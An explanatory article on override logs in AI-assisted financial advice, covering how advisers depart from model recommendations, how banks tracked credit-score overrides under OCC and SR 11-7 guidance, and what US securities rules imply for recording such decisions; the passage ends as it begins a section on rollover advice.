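# Override logs in AI-assisted financial advice: recording when and why advisers depart from a model's recommendation

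## How an adviser and a model produce a recommendation together

An override log records what financial advisers do with software recommendations. Each entry starts with a model recommendation, which is the output a system shows an adviser for a particular client before the adviser decides what to tell the client. The adviser accepts the recommendation by passing it on unchanged, or overrides it by ignoring, altering or reversing it. The log also records the reason for each override. The practice is decades old in bank lending and much newer in financial advice.

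An adviser is licensed or authorised to give clients personal investment recommendations. The adviser asks about income, savings, debts, family plans and tolerance for losses, records the answers in a document that British firms call a fact-find, and recommends what to buy, keep or sell. *Understanding financial advice market*, a 2025 survey of over 4,100 firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a typical adviser with 150 clients and about £250,000 of assets for each. Pensions and retirement are the main objective for 69% of firms' clients. A suitability duty allows only recommendations that fit the client's circumstances, and a best-interest duty requires that the recommendation serve the client's interest. Local rules define these duties differently, but both tie the advice to facts about one person. Buying software does not discharge either duty, so an adviser who passes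 on a computed portfolio still needs grounds for thinking it right for that client.

### A client, a model and a house

This invented case is used throughout. A client aged 62 has £500,000 to invest. Her adviser's firm has a model that uses the fact-find to generate a recommendation, in this case 70% in equities (company shares, usually held through funds) and the rest in bonds and cash. At the meeting, she says she plans to buy a house in 18 months and will need about £180,000 of the money for it, which the fact-find does not show. The adviser recommends 45% in equities instead.

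The model's 70% in equities is a common allocation. In the FCA's *Wealth management survey report 2026* (2026), which covers firms that manage portfolios on clients' behalf, the most common active portfolios hold 60% to 79% in equities. The adviser's figure is lower because the model was never told that the client needs £180,000 for a house in 18 months, not because it misjudged how much risk she can stand. The house money should not be in shares, because a fall might not reverse in time. If the £180,000 is held in cash and the model's 70% is applied to the remaining £320,000, £224,000 goes into equities, which is 44.8% of the whole.

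Some departures are less well justified. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Canadian evidence that advisers' characteristics, such as the investments they prefer for themselves, explain more of the variation in client portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon. An adviser who puts everyone in 45% equities would have chosen the same allocation for this client. A reviewer who saw only the allocation could not tell the two advisers apart, which is a large part of why override logs include reasons.

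### The systems that feed advice

Risk profiling is the most familiar of these systems and the easiest to overlook as a model. It turns a client's answers to a questionnaire into a score or band, such as 6 on a scale of 10. An adviser overrides it by placing the client in a different band from the one the score gives. FCA figures show that around 80% of British advice firms use external risk-profiling questionnaires to help assess a client's ability to bear losses. Because a questionnaire looks like a form, an adviser who moves a client from 6 to 4 may not think of this as overruling anything, even though the score usually feeds into later steps.

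What comes next is often a portfolio optimiser. It takes the risk band, the time horizon, any restrictions, and estimates of how each type of asset will perform and fluctuate. It returns percentages. Feng and colleagues describe the same sequence in automated advice services: a questionnaire, then portfolio construction with Modern Portfolio Theory or an extension of it, then monitoring and rebalancing. The theory, which goes back to Harry Markowitz in 1952, trades expected return against variance. In its simplest form, with equities and cash only, the share to hold in equities is

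w = (μ − r) / (λσ²)

where μ is the expected return on equities, r the return on cash, σ the volatility of equities and λ the client's aversion to risk. Suppose equities should beat cash by 4 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16%. A client with λ of about 2.2 then gets 70%.

Here, an adviser overrides the model by choosing different weights, or different funds at the same weights. An adviser could also depart from the model without appearing to. Raising λ to about 3.5 yields 45%, so an adviser who wanted that figure could record the client as more risk-averse than she is, rerun the optimiser and accept the result. The portfolio would be the same as with an open override, but the file would contain a false statement about the client.

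InvestmentNews' *AI moves from novelty to backbone as advisors reshape their fintech stacks* (2026) reports that about 74% of respondents to a large American survey used portfolio management software, up from around 67% a year earlier. That category includes more than optimisers, the tools that propose portfolio weights, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many advisers see a proposed allocation.

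"Next best action" systems use balances, transactions, birthdays, policy renewal dates and notes of past contact from a whole client list to produce prompts about individual clients, such as to call one, rebalance an account or invest idle cash. The adviser overrides a prompt by dismissing it or by doing something else for the client. In the invented case, such a system might well flag £180,000 in cash as money to invest a few months after the meeting, and the adviser would have to override it for the same reason as before.

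Few figures have been published on these prompts. The Kitces Report's *The Technology That Independent Financial Advisors Actually Use And Like* (2025), a study of American advisers, sorts software into 45 categories, none of them for these prompts. The nearest is probably "agentic AI assistants", one of the few categories in which more than 5% of advisers planned a change within a year. According to the law firm Goodwin, the uses of generative AI listed by FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, include "Personalization and Recommendation", the tailoring of products, services or content to a customer. FINRA names summarising and extracting information as the most common use among its member firms.

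The newest models used in financial advice are language models that draft recommendations. They take a meeting transcript, the fact-find, a template and an instruction, and produce the text of an email, a financial plan or a suitability report. Feng and colleagues separate this generative work, which explains and communicates, from analytical work, which optimises allocations and forecasts risk. The distinction is useful, but the two overlap in practice because a model asked to write up a recommendation may also supply one, by filling a gap in the notes with a plausible product or percentage. An override of a draft is therefore a change to its substance (the product, the amount, the stated risk level or the reason given to the client), not just its tone.

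Recent growth in advisers' use of AI has been at this stage. Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026) reports that 40% of British advisers said their firm was using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting. Financial Planning Today's *Nearly half of financial advisers are now using AI tools* (2026) gives the figure a year earlier as 11%, and splits the 2026 figure into 62% at firms with six or more advisers and 24% at smaller ones. The survey covered only 200 advisers, and "implementing" can mean that a firm has only a contract and a pilot. A year earlier, the FCA asked firms whether they would use AI within their advice processes, and 14% of small firms, 38% of medium-sized firms and 52% of large firms said yes. The two surveys are compatible, since counting advisers gives large firms more weight than counting firms does.

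American figures are higher for general tools and lower for advice itself. T3 / Inside Information's *Live from T3* (2026) found that 52% of 2,906 respondents used at least one search or generative AI tool, up from 41% in 2025. About 43% used AI notetakers, which InvestmentNews notes have begun to fill in client records and draft follow-up messages. But in ThinkAdvisor's *New Advisor Survey Finds Rapid Attitude Shift on AI* (2025), only 29% of advisers used AI tools to develop personalised financial plans. The Kitces Report found that fewer than a quarter of advisers used AI for any one of seven business activities. It suggested that true adoption across most core functions was probably no more than 10%, because many document-reading tools are not really AI.

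In the same study, advisers mostly wanted AI to speed up work that they would then review, and they were least inclined to fully automate preparing the financial plan. Similarly, in a survey by the software company Advisor360°, 93% of advisers called control over decisions and advice non-negotiable when they use AI. Advisers thus say they expect to make the final decision, but these findings don't show how often that decision differs from the model's recommendation.

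### Five things an adviser can do

| Response | What the adviser does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Passes the recommendation on unchanged | Recommends 70% in equities |
| Change | Keeps the proposal but alters part of it | Recommends the same funds with 45% in equities |
| Rejection | Declines it and puts nothing in its place | Makes no investment recommendation until she has bought the house |
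| Substitution | Recommends something of a different kind | Recommends a fixed-term deposit and an annuity |
| Silent non-use | Leaves no response to it | Works out 45% on paper and never opens the model's screen |

Change, rejection and substitution are all overrides. Silent non-use is an unrecorded override if the adviser saw the 70% and chose to disregard it, but if the adviser never saw it, there was no decision to record. The system usually cannot distinguish these cases, because even if the page loaded, the adviser may have been looking at something else, or an assistant may have opened it.

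The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the adviser could have overridden, so it depends on how a firm counts recommendations that received no response. Suppose a system issues 200 recommendations in a quarter, and the adviser accepts 120, records an override on 30 and leaves 50 unanswered (invented figures). Counting all 200 in the denominator gives a rate of 15%, excluding the 50 gives 20%, and treating them as overrides gives 40%. The rate is hard to interpret unless the firm says which method it used. Acceptances also need care, since some may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

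Drafted text creates a different counting problem, because advisers change nearly every draft before it reaches a client, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Much of the appeal of a draft is that it can be edited. In Financial Planning's *Advisors still in 'collective dabbler' stage of AI adoption*, the consultant Michael Kitces argues that editing an email is much easier than creating one. Suppose the model drafts a 2,000-word suitability report for the 62-year-old client. The adviser rewrites 300 words to sound less stiff, then replaces "70%" with "45%". Software that compares the two versions will register a heavy edit of the prose and a two-character change in the number, but only the change in the number is an override. If the firm counts every edited draft as an override, its override rate will approach 100%, but if it counts only the drafts that advisers discard,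 it will miss this case.

Some departures leave no difference between the model's final output and the adviser's recommendation, because the adviser changes the input instead. An adviser can reword the instruction until the language model produces a draft with the desired answer, then send that draft unchanged. Or the adviser can add the house purchase to the fact-find and run the portfolio model again. If the model handles the new fact properly, it returns something near 45% and the adviser accepts it. The client gets the same advice as with an override, and the fact-find is now correct. But a log that keeps only the final run will show an acceptance and won't record that the adviser caught an omission.

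### Three records of one decision

Firms that use models in advice may hold up to three records of the same decision, and one record does not necessarily replace the others.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms may store prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting, and track which model version they used and when. In the invented case, such a log would hold the fact-find as the model received it, the model's 70%, the version number and the time. It would not hold the adviser's 45%, because it covers only the model's part in the recommendation.

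The suitability file records the client's circumstances and objectives, the recommendation, and why the recommendation suits the client. Compliance staff and outside reviewers read a sample of these files; British firms told the FCA that they review around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice and around 20% for ongoing advice. The client's file would record the 45% and, if the adviser was careful, the house, but it need not mention that a model had proposed anything.

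The override log records the step between the model's 70% and the adviser's 45%, including the reason for the difference. A reviewer might reconstruct part of this by matching the other two records, provided that both identify the client in the same way and the reviewer knows to look. The match would still not show whether the adviser had seen the model's figure before settling on another, and it would not always reveal why the adviser departed from it. The file is where the adviser records why 45% suits the client, while the log is for recording why the adviser departed from 70%. Here the house is the reason for both, but an adviser who simply distrusts the model could write an equally good file and depart from 70% because of that distrust.

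A recording or AI transcript of the meeting might be the only other record that mentions the house, but its status is unsettled. In InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025), the securities lawyer A. Valerie Mirko asks whether such material becomes a business record, and whether a firm should keep the audio or the transcript. The same article cites a July 2025 compliance survey in which 40% of firms had formally adopted AI tools for internal purposes, but only 15% had policies and procedures for how employees use them.

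## How banks learned to track overrides of credit scores and other models

Banks had to keep track of overrides long before advice firms did, and the decision they recorded was simpler. A credit scoring model turns the facts in a loan application into a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank chooses a cut-off, say 200, then lends to people who score above it and turns down those below it. A loan officer who approves an applicant with 185, or declines one with 230, has overridden the model.

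*Credit Scoring Models* (1997) is an early and detailed discussion of these decisions. It is a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks. Such models were by then more than 50 years old, and banks used them for credit cards, mortgages and small-business loans. The OCC wrote the bulletin after its examiners found banks misusing the models. Some banks had not trained staff to monitor them, some applied a model to products or regions it was not designed for, and some allowed "excessive overrides".

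### Reasons and tracking reports

The OCC did not want banks to ban overrides. It sorted them by their grounds:

- Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of application. A bank might, for example, decline anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the score.
- Informational overrides rest on facts that the model lacks or seldom sees. The OCC's examples are large deposits at the bank and sufficient collateral.
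- Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling".

In the hypothetical advice case, the house purchase is grounds for an informational override. An adviser who puts every client in 45% equities is acting on intuition or on a personal policy the firm never approved.

A reviewer has to check each kind of override differently. For a policy override, the reviewer only needs to confirm that the application fell under the rule. The reviewer can check an informational override against a document, such as a deposit statement, and if the same fact keeps coming up, the bank can consider adding it to the model. For an intuitive override, the reviewer can examine only how the loan turned out.

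The OCC wanted a special report on all overrides, arranged by reason, to check that they complied with the bank's policy and to monitor how the resulting loans performed. Banks were to phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective. But a borrower's creditworthiness normally took up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, and by then the economy or the bank's own marketing might have changed. The OCC therefore also recommended a "portfolio chronology log", a record of events that affected lending, which many banks did not keep. Without one, a reviewer looking at bad loans from two years earlier would struggle to tell poor judgment by loan officers from a change in the bank's strategy.

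In 1997 the OCC also told banks to set maximum override rates, but it gave no figure. A reasonable maximum depended on the product, whether the model made the decision or only assisted a person, and how recently the bank had moved away from purely human judgment. The OCC accepted a temporary rise in overrides while staff gained confidence in a new system. It wanted banks to monitor override rates to check the model as well as the staff, because a high rate might mean that the model was missing an important factor.

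### High-side and low-side rates

Vendors of scoring models broadly agreed on what high-side and low-side overrides were, but they calculated the rates in different ways. The OCC recommended these definitions:

high-side override rate = applicants declined above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

low-side override rate = applicants approved below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

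Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank with a cut-off score of 200, and 600 score above it and 400 below. Loan officers decline 30 of the 600 and approve 40 of the 400. The high-side override rate is 30/600, or 5%, and the low-side override rate is 40/400, or 10%. A single combined rate of 70/1,000, or 7%, would not show that officers were twice as likely to reverse a refusal as an approval.

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower approved through a low-side override repays. A high-side override produces no loan, so the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

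A rising high-side override rate can mean the cut-off is out of date. In one of the OCC's examples, a score of 200 originally goes with 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later with only 30. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but a bank that lends at 200 now takes on about twice as many bad accounts at that score. Officers who notice this may start declining people just above 200, one at a time. Raising the cut-off would treat all those applicants alike, and the OCC called moving the cut-off the easiest adjustment a bank could make.

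Some banks used a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. In the OCC's example, an analyst decides applications that score from 190 to 210. These banks commonly counted only declines above the band and approvals below it as overrides, and left applications inside it out of the analysis. Suppose the bank in the invented example adopts such a band and its 1,000 applications turn out as follows.

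| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 210 | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| 190 to 210 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Below 190 | 300 | 9 | 291 |

The bank's method gives a high-side rate of 20/500, or 4%, and a low-side rate of 9/300, or 3%. The OCC called this practice inappropriate and recommended using the upper score, here 210, as the cut-off for the analysis. With that cut-off, the high-side rate is still 4%, but the low-side rate rises to (110 + 9)/(200 + 300), or 23.8%.

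The OCC counted decisions inside the band as overrides because they help to show how well the model assesses marginal applicants. If they didn't count, a bank could also lower its override rate just by widening the band, and a band from 150 to 250 would remove nearly every judgment call from the figures. A bank could reasonably object that the model recommends nothing inside the band, so an analyst who approves someone with a score of 200 has not overridden anything. Reporting the band on its own line, with the number approved and declined, would largely address both concerns. An advice firm similarly has to decide whether to count recommendations that advisers leave unanswered.

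### Comparing overrides across groups of applicants

The OCC's other concern was discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex and national origin, and the Fair Housing Act does the same for home loans. If a bank lends strictly by score, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so the OCC did not see different answers to them as disparate treatment (treating similar people differently on a forbidden ground). A bank loses that defence once its staff can override the score.

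Examiners looked for pairs of applicants with similar scores and different results. Suppose the cut-off is 200, and an officer overrides the score to approve a white applicant who scored 188 but declines a Black applicant who scored 190. The examiner reads both files and checks whether the declined applicant was equally qualified. If the approved applicant had large deposits at the bank and the other had none, the informational ground explains the difference. If both had similar deposits, or the only reason on file is a gut feeling, the bank lacks a good explanation for the difference. Examiners could also compare Black applicants whom officers had declined despite passing scores with white applicants who had similar scores and were approved.

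This comparison requires individual files as well as override rates, because two groups can have the same rate even when officers demand much better reasons from one of them. A gap between the rates can also reflect a real difference in deposits or collateral.

In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who signed the bulletin, warned that banks that overrode scores too often risked applying lending criteria unevenly. He did not object to a bank wanting to expand one area of lending, as long as it made its overrides "on a fair and equal basis".

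An officer could also favour an applicant before there was a score to override. In the OCC's examples, an officer described credit information subjectively before entering it, or helped one applicant but not another to improve their qualifications. Override rates would not show either practice, nor would they show an adviser changing the risk aversion entered for a client to get the portfolio the adviser wants. The OCC wanted clear guidelines on how much help staff could give applicants, and on who could override a score and when.

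### The 2011 guidance: overrides as evidence about the model

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models of all kinds, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in June 2017 with technical changes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. It lists managing client assets among the uses of models, so the guidance could cover a bank's portfolio optimiser.

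The agencies expected that users of virtually any model would sometimes override it based on expert judgment. They took these overrides as an indication that the model had limitations or was in some respect not performing as intended. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment. The agencies discussed overrides under model validation, which means checking that a model works as it should, whereas the OCC in 1997 had been at least as concerned with keeping staff consistent.

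How far this inference holds depends on why advisers override the model. If advisers at a firm keep overriding a portfolio model because clients mention house purchases, the firm has learned that its fact-find needs a question about them. If they keep overriding it on intuition, they may distrust a good model. Overrides that consistently improve results are much stronger evidence of a fault in the model than a high override rate, but the firm must be able to measure the results.

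The agencies also warned that model users are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them. They were writing about challenges in general, but the point applies to overrides. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume has a reason to reverse the model's refusals but not its approvals. That alone could make the low-side override rate twice the high-side rate. An adviser who earns more from one product is similarly unlikely to override a model that recommends it, so a lack of overrides is weak evidence that the model is right.

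### What replaced these texts in April 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's 1997 bulletin and its version of the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The same day, the three agencies issued new joint guidance, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve, to replace SR 11-7. The lending statutes behind the OCC's comparison of applicants remain in force, but its published description of how examiners used overrides is gone. Smaller banks also face fewer routine checks. Since January 2026, OCC policy has not required a fair-lending risk assessment in every examination cycle for banks with up to $30 billion in assets (Wellman, 2025, *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks*).

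The word "override" does not appear in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The closest term is "overlay", which appears once as a possible response to a model that no longer performs as expected and once as an adjustment that a bank can support with its monitoring of a vendor's model. An overlay is usually a standing correction to a model's output across many cases, such as a margin added to every loss estimate, rather than one person's decision about one customer. The agencies still recommend ongoing monitoring and feedback from users, and a bank could well analyse overrides under either heading, but the agencies no longer ask for that analysis.

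The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they may act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) from its scope, along with simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. At a large bank that gives investment advice, a portfolio optimiser would probably still count as a model. A risk questionnaire that only adds up points might not, and a language model that drafts suitability reports would not.

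In its April bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". A Reuters report from 12 June, published by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, mentions the request only as a plan, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it by late November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a separate request, from the FDIC alone, about how it examines banks' information technology.

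On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners to evaluate how banks use AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. The title is the federal government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

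The OCC framework's treatment of human review is the part closest to overrides. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or modify the system's actions, and merely clicking a button to approve them may not be meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. In 1997 the OCC worried about staff who overrode scores too often, and now it must also consider reviewers who approve everything.

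An override log could help a bank show that its reviewers sometimes reject or change outputs, but the OCC's framework does not seem to call for one by name. The closest reference in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* is to records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. The law firm Steptoe lists override procedures among the documents a bank might show an examiner, but that is the firm's own advice.

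### Stricter rules elsewhere

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Some banks can use their own ratings of borrowers in this calculation, so an analyst who overrides a model to raise a borrower's rating can reduce the capital the bank needs. National regulators turned these standards into local rules. In *Overrides* (2006), for example, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) told banks to specify when human judgment could override a rating, to name who approved overrides, and to track the performance of overridden ratings separately. Banks also had to monitor cases where someone had altered the model's inputs or excluded variables. SAMA now marks this text as no longer applicable, but each country that adopted the Basel standards has its own version, which may still apply.

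The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further. Its *Model Management Standards* (2022) apply to every type of model, and it describes them as minimum requirements. They appear to be in force. Louw says so in *CBUAE Model Management Standards for UAE Banks*, a consultancy's guide for 2026, and adds that they cover AI models.

The CBUAE's section *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override a model. Staff must document and justify each override and get approval at the right level, and the risk management function must review business lines' overrides before they take effect. Reports on overrides go as high as the board. The American agencies had said that frequent overrides were often a sign that a model needed revision. The CBUAE requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially.

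The CBUAE also forbids banks to ignore an approved model's outputs, even when they are bad for business. This stops salespeople from dismissing a sound model because they dislike its results. But the rule would cause problems if applied literally to individual advice. The adviser in the invented case has to depart from the 70%, and cannot realistically wait for a risk department to approve the change during the client meeting.

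### What carries over to advice

The OCC's three grounds are a natural starting point for an advice firm's reason codes. Its insistence on counting the awkward cases also applies, as does the practice of separating overrides by direction, but the rates have to be calculated differently. A loan officer can override a score only by declining an applicant above the cut-off or approving one below it, so each rate has its own denominator. Advice has no single cut-off, and an adviser can move almost any client's portfolio towards more risk or less, so both rates are shares of all proposed portfolios. If advisers receive 100 proposed portfolios, reduce the equities in 12 and increase them in 3, the rates are 12% and 3%. This method still counts a change from 70% to 68% the same as a change from 70% to 45%, and it leaves out cases where an adviser recommends an annuity instead.

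Comparing similar clients is possible in financial advice but harder than in lending. A firm could take clients in the same risk band and check whether its advisers reduce equities more often for women than for men. But whereas a credit score is meant to summarise how likely someone is to repay, clients in the same risk band can differ in their debts, their families and when they need the money. The firm would have to match clients on those facts too, and many advisers have too few clients to yield many matches.

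Lending and financial advice differ most in their outcomes. A borrower either repays or defaults, usually within a period that the bank can plan for, and the bank bears the loss. Advice has no equivalent event. Of the client's £500,000, the model recommends putting £350,000 in equities and the adviser recommends £225,000. If shares rise 20% before she buys the house, the override costs her £25,000 in gains on equities, less whatever the other £125,000 earned elsewhere. If shares fall 20%, it spares her a loss of the same size. The adviser's reasoning is equally good in both cases, so a tracking report that scored overrides by investment return, as banks score theirs by whether borrowers default, would mostly measure the stock market's movements.

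## What United States securities rules ask a firm to prove

No federal securities rule seems to require an override log by name. American bank regulators once told banks to track overrides, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no equivalent for investment advice. Its rules require firms to give sound advice, keep certain records and supervise their staff. The case for an override log is that it would make it easier for a firm to prove it met those duties.

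The duties depend on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer, which typically earns commissions on transactions, must follow Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) when it recommends securities to retail customers. An investment advisory firm, which typically charges a continuing fee, owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Final Rules and Guidance on the Standards of Conduct* (2019), the SEC declined to put both under one standard because the two kinds of firm play different roles. However, the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* of April 2023 on care obligations describes the two standards as generally yielding "substantially similar results".

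### The care obligation

Under Reg BI's care obligation, a broker-dealer must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the best interest of the particular customer. The SEC judges this by what the adviser reasonably knew at the time, so advice that was sound when given does not become a breach because the market later falls. The firm therefore benefits from having evidence of what the adviser knew and when.

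Suppose the 62-year-old client in the invented case lived in the United States. SEC staff expect a firm to consider a client's time horizon and need for cash, and to have reason to believe that its advice does not rest on materially incomplete information. Once she mentions the house purchase, the model's recommendation of 70% in equities rests on incomplete information. An adviser who passed it on unchanged would probably breach the care obligation, which calls for the override to 45%. A dated log entry recording the model's 70%, the house purchase and the adviser's 45% would help the firm prove that the adviser knew about the purchase and acted on it.

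The staff also said that an adviser cannot rely solely on the firm's list of approved investments, because advisers must personally understand what they recommend. The staff were not writing about models, but it is hard to see why an adviser could rely more on a model than on a list compiled by the firm's own analysts. Advisers therefore also need reasons for accepting a model's recommendation, and a log that records reasons only for overrides would not include them.

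Under Reg BI, a broker-dealer should also generally consider the reasonably available alternatives it offers, which goes beyond the older suitability rules. A rejected model recommendation is one such alternative, so an override entry is evidence that the adviser compared at least two options, though that may not be enough. SEC staff likely would not accept a comparison of share classes of a single fund, and a choice between putting 70% and putting 45% in the same funds looks almost as narrow. The staff also want the comparison to begin before the adviser decides what to recommend, so a reason the adviser types during the meeting is much better evidence than one added at the end of the quarter.

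### What the SEC said about written reasons

When the SEC proposed Reg BI, Fidelity and Wells Fargo were among the commenters on this part of the rule. Some commenters feared that a duty to consider alternatives would effectively require firms to document the basis of every recommendation. The SEC did not require this, but in the adopting release, which explains the final rule, it encouraged firms to decide which recommendations to document based on risk. Its examples were recommendations of complex products and recommendations that seem inconsistent with the customer's objectives.

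Some overrides fit that description. An adviser who moves a cautious client from the bond funds the model recommended into a structured product should write down why. A change from 70% in equities to 68% hardly needs explaining. The invented case is less obvious because 45% is a cautious allocation. It could still look wrong to a reviewer whose copy of the fact-find does not mention the house.

SEC staff have since encouraged more documentation. In the 2023 bulletin, they suggested that advisers who decide not to obtain information normally included in a client's profile should consider documenting why it isn't relevant. In a 2022 bulletin on account recommendations, they warned that a firm may struggle to demonstrate compliance if it has not documented the basis for certain recommendations. Neither suggestion is binding. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*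 (2020) includes the standard caveat that staff guidance has no legal force and creates no new obligations. Such guidance still gives firms a fair idea of what an examiner will ask for.

### Records that firms must already make

Exchange Act Rule 17a-3 lists the records broker-dealers must make. For Reg BI, these include all information the firm collects from and provides to a retail customer under the regulation, and the identity of the person responsible for the account. A broker-dealer therefore has to record the house purchase, but not a model's recommendation of 70% from before the adviser heard about the purchase.

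Advisers Act Rule 204-2 requires investment advisory firms to keep written communications that relate to any recommendation "made or proposed to be made", and a memorandum of each order that identifies who recommended the trade. A firm can argue that the rule doesn't cover the model's 70%, even though the figure was a proposal that never reached the client and so might count as "proposed to be made". The rule applies to written communications that the firm sends or receives, and the figure only appeared on its own adviser's screen. That argument gets weaker if the adviser forwards the figure to a colleague and they discuss it in writing.

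| Fact in the invented case | Broker-dealer (Rule 17a-3) | Advisory firm (Rule 204-2) |
|---|---|---|
| The client plans to buy a house | Must record it | Must keep it if she says so in writing |
| The adviser recommends 45% | Must record any orders that follow | Must keep written advice and record any orders |
| The model proposed 70% | No specific requirement | Arguable |
| Why the adviser departed from 70% | No specific requirement | Must keep it only if it is in a covered communication |

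An override log adds the two things missing from the broker-dealer's required records. A firm that creates the log voluntarily may still have to preserve it, because separate retention rules cover many internal business communications. An examiner can also ask to see it.

### Compliance programmes at advisory firms

The fiduciary duty has no checklist of documents, but Rule 206(4)-7, usually called the compliance rule, requires firms to organise themselves to meet it. An advisory firm must adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

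The important word here is "implement." Suppose a firm's policy tells advisers to check every model recommendation against the client's circumstances, and the model produces 1,000 recommendations in a year. A record of 60 overrides with specific reasons would be some evidence that advisers do the checking. Without any such records, it would be unclear whether the model was right every time or nobody checked. The firm could also examine the reasons in its annual review.

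Two SEC enforcement cases show how the compliance rule can apply to people who work with models, though neither involved an adviser overriding a model's recommendation for an individual client. In 2018, AEGON USA Investment Management and three affiliates in the Transamerica group agreed to pay about $97 million. The SEC found that they had sold investment products based on quantitative models without confirming that the models worked. An inexperienced junior analyst had developed the models, which contained many errors.

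In the second case, from January 2025, the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. According to the SEC, the firm's staff had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made. An adviser who misstates a client's risk aversion to get a preferred portfolio does something similar on a small scale.

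### Supervision under FINRA Rule 3110

Broker-dealers also answer to FINRA, whose Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance and fits the firm's business. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) has to review the firm's transactions, and the firm needs written evidence of the review.

A supervisor who sees only the trades can check them against the client's profile but cannot tell when the adviser departed from the recommendation of the firm's model. Override entries would let the supervisor focus on cases in which the adviser took more risk than the model recommended or picked a product that pays the firm more. They would also help prove that the supervisor reviewed those cases, if someone recorded the review.

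The log could be most useful after something has gone wrong. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* describes a duty, with reference to Rule 3110, to establish the root cause of misconduct, its extent and any harm to customers. It lists customer profiling and the completion of account documents among the traditional subjects of internal reviews. If a firm discovers that an adviser entered a false risk aversion for one client, it has to find out how many other clients' profiles he altered. If the system kept every earlier input and abandoned run, the firm can search for other profiles that changed just before the adviser accepted a recommendation; otherwise, it may have to ask the clients.

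FINRA's rules are meant to be neutral about technology. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He wants firms to have accountable people looking at the results of their models.

FINRA's most detailed suggestions are in the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report. They include logging prompts and outputs, tracking model versions, and "human-in-the-loop review of model outputs", with regular checks for errors or bias. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the section as significantly more specific on monitoring than the 2025 report. But FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" these practices, and it does not mention override logs. The section is also about generative AI, so it may not cover a conventional portfolio optimiser.

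FINRA suggests that firms using AI agents consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions and where to put human oversight. It worries that complicated, multi-step reasoning will make outcomes hard to trace. An override log would not solve that problem, because an adviser can reject an agent's proposal without knowing how the agent arrived at it.

FINRA released the report on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA does not seem to have released the next report as of 4 December 2026.

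### Rollovers, where a regulator did ask for reasons

The Labor Department has gone further than the SEC on rollover advice. In a rollover, a client moves retirement savings out of an employer's plan, often into an individual account that the adviser's firm manages for a fee. The firm earns nothing if the money stays in the plan. Federal pension law restricts fiduciary advisers from giving advice that increases their own pay, unless they qualify for an exemption.

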